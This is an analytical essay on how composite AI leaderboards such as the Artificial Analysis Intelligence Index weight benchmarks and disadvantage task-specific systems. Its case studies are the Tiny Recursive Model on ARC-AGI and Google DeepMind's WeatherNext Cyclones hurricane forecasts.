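A system that completed every task in Terminal-Bench-Science and scored zero on everything else would get 15 points out of 100. It might get 20 if it declined to answer the AA-Omniscience questions, because 5% of the index rewards models for not guessing when they don't know a fact.

Artificial Analysis gives 20 points to Inkling 2 Mini, a small open model released in November. The best general model at the launch of version 5 completed only 63% of the science tasks, so the imaginary system would be far better at scientific work than anything on the list. That advantage would count for little in the overall score. Mistral Large 4 has 26 points overall, according to Raschka, although it scores only 13 out of 100 on the science area, where the imaginary system would score 60.

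Even this example overstates how well a specialist would score. Terminal-Bench-Science covers five areas of science and engineering, and a system built only for the life sciences, for example, would complete only some of its tasks. If the five areas were the same size, a perfect result on one would add three points to the index.

The same skill affects the ranking more when a general model has it. If Anthropic could raise Claude Opus 5.5's result on Terminal-Bench-Science from 59 to 100 without affecting its other results, the model's index score would rise by about six points, twice the gap between first and third place. A company with an excellent scientific system would therefore affect the ranking more by selling its methods to the developer of a general model than by entering the system itself. General models on GLUE similarly used specialised WNLI methods to raise their overall scores.

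### Narrower indexes

Artificial Analysis also publishes the Decision Index, a composite for models that only choose between given options. In one of its examples, a customer complains that payments have been failing for three days. A decision model decides which team should handle the message, whether it is urgent and how upset the customer is, and gives a probability for every option. It does this in one call, which makes it cheap and fast, but it could not write the spreadsheets or software that the Intelligence Index requires.

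Version 2.1 of the Decision Index combines six tests. Decisions about résumés, invoices and research papers have a weight of 30%. Judgements about workplace documents, factual knowledge, reasoning, and consistency when a question is reworded have 15% each, and deciding when to use a software tool has 10%. For five of the tests, the score on each question is

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²),

where p is the probability the model gave its chosen answer, and c is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer with a probability of 0.9 scores 99.5. A wrong answer scores 9.5 with the same probability and 32 with a probability of 0.6. The formula rewards models that know when they are likely to be wrong, which is valuable to a company that wants to pass doubtful cases to a person.

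The Decision Index gives a cheap, narrow product a ranking in which it can compete. It is still an overall score, though, and 30% of it comes from knowledge and reasoning tests adapted from AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam. A model built only to process invoices would lose points for not knowing physics. The index covers a narrower range of abilities than a general index does, but a model that specialises in only part of that range has the same difficulty as before.

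Artificial Analysis has a third kind of index for people in a single field, such as law, medicine or finance. Each index weights abilities by how often the work requires them. In the finance and accounting index, business knowledge and longer office work, such as building spreadsheets, each have a weight of 30%. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the tests in six of these indexes, and all six include AA-Omniscience and AA-Briefcase. Because the indexes mostly reweight the same tests, they help a lawyer or accountant choose a general model more than they help a legal or accounting system compete.

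### The case for one number

An overall score would be easy to defend if models that did well on one task did well on all the others. There is good evidence that they tend to. Statisticians measure this tendency by finding the weighted combination of results, called a component, that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In *Harbor-Index* (2026), one component explains 67.1% of the variance across benchmarks, but only 32.0% across individual tasks.

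Part of this difference probably comes from chance. A model may pass or fail a single task by luck, and much of that luck averages out over a whole benchmark. The lower figure therefore doesn't prove that two thirds of a model's performance on a task comes from a skill specific to that task, but it does mean that a general score predicts performance on a single task much less accurately than the average over many.

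The result also depends on which models are compared. Tests tend to rank models in the same order when the models range from very weak to very strong. Claude Opus 5.5 scored far above the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 both on Terminal-Bench-Science (59% to 20%) and overall (58 to 36). But Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each led on two of the four tests in the table above. A common factor can separate strong models from weak ones and still be of little use for choosing between the best two.

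A more basic problem is that specialised systems are usually missing from the data. The correlations come from general models, whose developers tend to improve many abilities at once with more data, more computing power and better training. A system built for one task doesn't follow this pattern, so even the highest score in the world on that task would be almost useless for predicting its other abilities.

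Another argument for one number is that averaging reduces error. Suppose a model has a general level of ability, and its result on any one task differs from that level by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ. With n independent tasks, the average estimates the general level with a standard error of

σ / √n.

Nine equally weighted tests would reduce the error to a third of the error from a single test. Because the Intelligence Index weights its tests unequally, their effective number is 8 (one divided by the sum of the squared weights), and the error would be 35% of the error from a single test.

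This argument assumes that the tasks are independent and are a random sample of all the tasks of interest. Neither assumption holds well here. If the random differences on every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.3, the nine tests would count as only about 2.6 independent tests. Some correlation is likely because models use software tools in six of the nine tests, which together have 70% of the weight. A model that handles such tools badly would do worse on all six.

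Artificial Analysis also chose its tests partly because they are hard for current models. For CritPt, it started with 70 problems and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in every attempt. Selecting for difficulty makes sense for a test that has to separate the best models, but the result is very different from a random sample of the tasks people want done.

Even with independent, randomly drawn tasks, the square-root rule would be less help to a buyer than it seems. It gives the error in estimating a model's general level, while many buyers want to know how the model will do on their own task. If that task is another random draw, the error in predicting the result is

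σ × √(1 + 1/n).

This is 1.41σ with one test and 1.05σ with nine, and it never falls below σ no matter how many tests the publisher adds. Averaging removes most of the uncertainty about the model's general level, but none of the uncertainty about how far its performance on the buyer's task differs from that level. Testing the model directly on that task removes much more of the uncertainty about how well it will do there.

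The square-root rule also applies to the questions within each test, and some of the tests are short. If the questions were random samples, the standard error of a model's overall score could reach 1.5 points, even without counting AA-Briefcase. Comparing two models on the same questions cancels some of this error, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that the leading model is better.

### One scale for every model

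Epoch AI, a research group, has a different way of producing a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models and benchmarks on the same scale, using results from many benchmarks that different models have taken. Their formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark, as a share of the maximum, as

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results.

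This method doesn't require testing every model on the same benchmarks, so researchers can compare models from different years, even after older benchmarks have become too easy. Researchers also don't have to choose weights, though they still have to choose which benchmarks to include. In June 2026, ProPakistani (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first among 198 models on the resulting Epoch Capabilities Index, with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160.

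The formula gives each model a single capability value, so it treats specialised systems very differently from how the Intelligence Index does. If a physics solver's only result is 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.1, the formula gives it a capability of about 160. It then predicts a score of 88% on any benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and the same a, even one that tests coding.

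The Intelligence Index would count the physics solver's missing results as zero and put it near the bottom. Epoch's formula would assume that the solver was equally capable at everything and could put it near the top. Ho and colleagues designed the formula for models whose abilities rise together, and it works well for them, but neither score would help someone who wanted to use the physics solver.

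### What the index measures

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found frequent weaknesses in how researchers defined the ability being tested, chose tasks to represent it and scored the results. Averaging more tests cannot correct weaknesses that the tests share.

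Artificial Analysis calls its index "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence" but warns that it may not suit every use. The company describes it as a primarily English, text-based set of tests. Raschka adds that it does not fully assess how well models handle images or other languages. A model's ability to translate between 200 languages would not raise its score.

The area names are also broader than the tests. Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 60% of the science score, and doing well on it requires working through a computer terminal. TAPE's protein models could not complete these tasks, although many biologists would consider the models' predictions scientific work. A low science score would therefore misrepresent such models.

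The meaning of the total has also changed quickly. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave more weight to tests in which models work as agents, carrying out several steps on their own. It changed the tests twice in September and again in October. Claude Fable 5.1's fall from 66 to 53 came entirely from such changes. For this reason, Raschka keeps each version's results separate.

These revisions can reasonably be defended. A fixed set of tests becomes useless once most models score close to 100, and the newer tests are closer to paid work than earlier exams were. FrontierCode, for example, grades a change to a program by whether its maintainers would accept it. The revisions make individual tests more valid, but they don't explain why coding and science should each make up a quarter of the index, and a publisher could make them without calculating a total.

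### Weights chosen by the user

Some of the disagreement would disappear if users set the weights. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) use economic theory to compare what leaderboards reward with what language model users need. They point out that leaderboard rankings don't account for the cost of running a model, so a slow, expensive system can rank first even if it is a poor choice for almost everyone. An improvement too small to change a model's rank also earns nothing, although it may be useful in practice. They recommend publishing figures such as model size, energy use and speed.

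Artificial Analysis publishes the average cost per task beside each Intelligence Index score but doesn't include it in the score. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task at launch, GPT-6 Astra $6.24 and GPT-6.1 Sol $1.27. Opus scores three points higher than Sol but costs $8.77 more per task, or about $2.90 per point. A user unwilling to pay that much per point would do better with Sol, even though it ranks third.

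Effort settings have a similarly large effect. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, which costs about a tenth as much. The lower score is one point below that of Claude Haiku 5.5 at its highest setting. A ranking that includes only the highest setting is most useful to users with difficult problems and large budgets.

Dynaboard, a 2021 platform by Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, let users make this kind of choice themselves. It ran submitted models on its own computers and measured their accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness to small changes in the text. It combined the results into one score, and users could change the weight of each measure and dataset. To put different units on one scale, Dynaboard estimated how large a change in each of the other measures was worth one point of accuracy, much like the price per point above. It ranked models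 separately for each language task.

Adjustable weights would also help the imaginary science system on the Intelligence Index. If a user raised the weight of Terminal-Bench-Science and lowered the other weights in proportion, the system would overtake GPT-6 Astra once that test had about 60% of the total weight.

Many readers would probably keep the default settings, though, so the default ranking would still matter, especially in the news and in marketing. A company could also advertise the weights that put its own product first.

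### Do developers train for the index?

The index would have its largest effect on task-specific systems if developers of general models worked on whatever raises their scores. They have the means to do so. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive but follows a much clearer method than creating meaningful tests. Artificial Analysis also tested Claude Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before the model's release, so a developer can get results before the public does.

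Artificial Analysis wrote in September that it was adding private tests "to prevent gaming". The share of the index with private questions or answers rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5. The change is a sensible precaution and evidence of a risk, but it doesn't show that any particular developer trained a model for the index.

GPT-6 Astra's results are consistent with such training but don't prove it. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model scored six points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, which added about two points at a weight of 5%. Its improvement on Terminal-Bench 4.0, from 40% to 59%, added nearly two more. Together, these changes account for about two thirds of the gain. But OpenAI had good reasons to make both improvements even without an index, because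 customers also want models that invent fewer facts and do better technical work. Astra also did worse than its predecessor on GDPval-AA, which had a weight of 10% at the time.

Models improved on Terminal-Bench-Science before the test joined the index. Terminal-Bench, the project behind the test, reports that the best model at the test's launch completed 30.0% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September, reached 63% in the results published on the day the test joined the index. The two sets of results may have used different agent software, but the test's 15% weight in the index cannot explain the improvement.

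Chatbot Arena, another ranking of general models, provides more direct evidence. It calculates ratings from people's votes between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best result is selecting for the rating, whatever else it is trying to improve. The finding shows that a prominent single number can influence which general model a company presents. But because Chatbot Arena uses votes instead of a fixed set of tasks, the finding doesn't show how strongly a weighted index does so.

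It also does not show that such selection reduces work on specialised systems. A developer that trains a general model for scientific workflows may take customers from a specialised product. If the index's 15% weight prompted that training, the index would have contributed to the loss. But the developer might do this work anyway because scientists will pay for it. Separating the two explanations would require evidence such as internal plans, or a comparison of similar tests inside and outside the index over the following year.

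## Puzzle solving and hurricane forecasting: task-specific systems judged on one task

A perfect scientific specialist would score about 15 out of 100 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but it would come first in a ranking on its own test. The Tiny Recursive Model, a small network for puzzles, and Google DeepMind's hurricane model have both benefited from being judged on one task. General models have since far surpassed the puzzle solver. The hurricane model has beaten the official track forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) two years in a row.

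### A network with seven million parameters

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests created by François Chollet. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers help little.

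Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which drafts a whole answer and then keeps revising it. The model stores the puzzle x, its current answer y and a set of working numbers z. One small network f updates both z and y:

z ← f(x, y, z), six times, then y ← f(y, z), once.

The model runs this cycle three times in each round, for up to 16 rounds. The network has two layers, but reusing it gives each round the depth of a 42-layer network. TRM can correct any part of the grid in a later round, whereas a language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and a single wrong piece can make the whole answer wrong.

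TRM learned from about a thousand puzzles for each version of the test, plus altered copies with different colours, rotations or positions. With so little data, a small network was an advantage. On Sudoku, which the paper also tested, TRM solved 87.4% of puzzles with two layers and 79.5% with four.

The model needs separate training for each kind of puzzle, and the best design also depends on the puzzle. Without attention, a mechanism for comparing different parts of the input, the model scored 87.4% on Sudoku but solved no mazes. With attention, it scored 74.7% on Sudoku and 85.3% on mazes. An average of the two tests would favor the version with attention, 80.0 to 43.7, even though it is worse at Sudoku.

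The version of TRM with attention scored 44.6% on the original ARC-AGI test and 7.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0% and 4.9%. DeepSeek R1, with about 96,000 times as many parameters as TRM, scored 15.8% and 1.3%. TRM's results were remarkable for its size, but they were never the highest, since xAI's Grok 4 had already scored 66.7% and 16.0%.

### General models pull ahead

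General models improved quickly over the following year. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the tests, listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 at the end of 2025, with 37.6%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's results in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize also runs a contest for systems that work offline on limited hardware. The winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%. The rules favour efficient systems, but an efficient system no longer has to be small. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open general model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four modest graphics chips. Copies of the model write small programs to transform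 the grids, test them and revise the answers.

| System | Year | Parameters | ARC-AGI-2 score | Reported cost or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 2025 | 7 million | 7.8% | About three days of training on four H100 chips |
| Best contest entry | 2025 | – | 24.0% | $0.20 per task |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | – | 37.6% | $2.20 per task |
| Frieder's entry | 2026 | 176 billion | 87.2% | Twelve hours on four L4 chips |
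| Best contest entry | 2026 | – | 91.3% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | – | 95.8% | – |

TRM's score comes from a public set of puzzles and the two winning contest scores come from a private one, so small differences between them mean little. But the gap between TRM and the 2026 systems is far too large to come from the difference in puzzles.

Small networks still cost much less. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It matched TRM on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost more than 67 cents to attempt a single ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, so a cheap system can stand out without having the top score. But neither small network is accurate enough for a user who needs most of the answers to be right.

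A specialist can also become unable to compete on a single-task benchmark when the organisers change the task. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts a system in an interactive environment where it must discover the rules and the goal. TRM produces one answer grid from one puzzle grid, so its developer would have to redesign it to take part.

### A prize for the idea

TRM owed much of its recognition to a prize for research papers. In 2025, ARC Prize gave it the $50,000 first-place paper award, twice what the top-scoring team in the contest received for its score. TRM's own score of 7.8% would have placed it about fourth. Even on its own task, TRM therefore benefited more from a panel that could reward a promising idea than it would have from a ranking by accuracy.

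The benchmark had already helped Jolicoeur-Martineau design TRM, which simplifies and improves on an earlier specialised network, the 27-million-parameter Hierarchical Reasoning Model. ARC Prize, the benchmark's organiser, tested that model closely on this one task. It found that correcting the model's answer over several rounds had doubled accuracy, from 19% to 39%, while the elaborate two-part structure had added only about three points. Jolicoeur-Martineau kept the repeated correction and replaced the two networks with one.

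The prize money came after the work was done. Jolicoeur-Martineau worked at a Samsung laboratory and credits the research institute Mila and Canada's Digital Research Alliance for computing resources. The model has inspired further research, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites a range of papers on how such networks work and how to improve them. It is harder to see who would pay for the puzzle solver itself, since few people need coloured grids completed for their own sake.

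### Forecasting a storm

Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, have killed more than 700,000 people in the past 50 years, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). The company's model, WeatherNext Cyclones, predicts a storm's track, the strength of its winds and how far they extend, up to 15 days ahead. It can produce 1,000 different forecasts for a storm, so forecasters can judge how likely each outcome is.

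The model is specialised in that it can only forecast the weather, but it is fairly general within that field. It predicts temperature, pressure, wind and other conditions around the world, as well as individual storms. Forecasters previously relied on coarse global models for a storm's track and detailed regional models for its intensity.

Official evaluations measure the two separately. Track error is the distance along the Earth's surface between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre. Intensity error is

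|v̂ − v|,

where v̂ is the predicted maximum sustained wind speed and v is the actual one, both in knots. If a forecast gives 100 knots and the storm reaches 115, the error is 15 knots. Evaluators average each kind of error over many forecasts made the same time ahead. They do not have to decide how many kilometres are worth one knot, as they would if they wanted a single score.

Even these simple measures depend on which forecasts are counted. The NHC's procedure excludes storms that are not tropical or subtropical at the time, and includes only cases in which every model predicted a storm. A referee in the journal paper's *Peer Review File* (2026) objected that this favours "cautious" systems that miss many storms but do well on the few they predict, and asked for each system's hit rate as well.

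### A decade's progress

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Nature*, August 2026) compares storm tracks predicted by WeatherNext Cyclones with those of the leading European global model, using storms from 2023 and 2024. WeatherNext Cyclones could forecast 27 hours further ahead than the European model at the same average error of 300 km. The European model had taken about a decade to extend its forecasts by 22 hours.

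The intensity comparison used HWRF, a regional hurricane model with a long record. WeatherNext Cyclones could forecast 40 hours further ahead than HWRF with the same average error of 15 knots. This comparison somewhat favors WeatherNext Cyclones, because newer regional models have replaced HWRF, and because WeatherNext Cyclones averages many forecasts, which tends to cancel out errors that a single forecast keeps. WeatherNext Cyclones also had a lower average intensity error than HAFS, one of the newer models, at almost all forecast lengths, but HAFS had the lower error in a fair number of individual cases.

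Alet and colleagues also tested how much the cyclone training contributed by comparing the model with a version trained only on global weather data. When both used the same standard software to find storms in their forecasts, cyclone training slightly reduced track errors, but only from about five days ahead, and hardly changed intensity errors. Intensity forecasts improved consistently when the model predicted each storm's winds directly. General weather forecasting therefore supplied most of the skill on tracks, while intensity needed a specialised output.

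Other general weather models have the same weakness. They divide the atmosphere into squares too large to capture the strongest winds near a storm's centre. An AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than one based on past averages. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to adjust the forecasts afterwards. In tests on 2025 storms, this cut the intensity error to about a third of its original size.

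The specialised part can also be separate from the general model. *TC-Next* (Wang and Chen, 2026) presents a cyclone model that reads global weather forecasts and satellite images. When given weather forecasts from WeatherNext Cyclones, it predicted storm intensity with lower average error than WeatherNext Cyclones itself. The test covered one season in the western Pacific and forecasts of up to 24 hours. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) presents a cyclone-only model and also reports better short-term intensity forecasts than GenCast, an earlier global model from Google DeepMind, with much less computation.

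### Against the official forecast

The NHC began using Google DeepMind's forecasts in 2025. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. The model's track forecasts were more accurate than those of any other publicly available model, and their advantage over the NHC's official forecast reached 30% at five days. Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the NHC's. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, which combines several models and corrects their usual errors.

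Lowry's figures come from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who is also a co-author of the *Nature* paper. Others can check them because the forecasts and the storms' positions are public. The NHC's forecasters see the model's predictions before issuing the official forecast, so the two are not independent.

The forecasters also want steadiness. A model may move a storm's predicted path back and forth every few hours, while the NHC prefers gradual changes because officials use its forecasts to plan evacuations. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, Google DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the NHC, but its predicted path at first shifted far more. Average error doesn't measure steadiness, so a single-task measure, like an overall score, can leave out something its users need.

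Google DeepMind's model has since forecast the Atlantic season's first hurricane, Isaias, in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the model correctly predicted the storm would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially predicted it would head towards Louisiana. One storm is weak evidence of accuracy, but the public can easily understand a success like this.

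### Users, funding and the projects nobody sees

A rich company paid for the hurricane model, and a public agency, the NHC, was ready to use it. NHC staff helped evaluate the model and co-wrote the paper. The agency's verification reports gave the developers an established way to show the model's worth, so they didn't need a prize or a place on a general AI leaderboard.

Public money had earlier funded a specialised system for the same task. According to Alet and colleagues, the NHC's intensity forecasts for Atlantic hurricanes barely improved between 1970 and 2010. The US Hurricane Forecast Improvement Project then invested heavily in HWRF, and researchers credit that model with much of the progress over the next decade. The forecast errors had been public for years before the project began, so progress required funding as well as measurement.

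None of these hurricane comparisons includes a general language model like those that now solve ARC puzzles. Such a model could probably run WeatherNext Cyclones, whose code and weights Google DeepMind has released, but the specialised system would still produce the forecast. The closest general competitors are global weather models, which already forecast storm tracks well, and a fairly simple correction can improve their intensity forecasts.

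Both systems appeared while composite indexes were drawing attention to general models, so those indexes do not prevent all specialised work. But two successes chosen because they became well known are weak evidence of how often such projects succeed. ARC Prize counted 1,455 teams in its 2025 contest, and only five won prizes for their scores. Contest records also leave out any researchers who never started such a project. Identifying them would require other evidence, such as rejected grant applications or interviews with people who changed fields.
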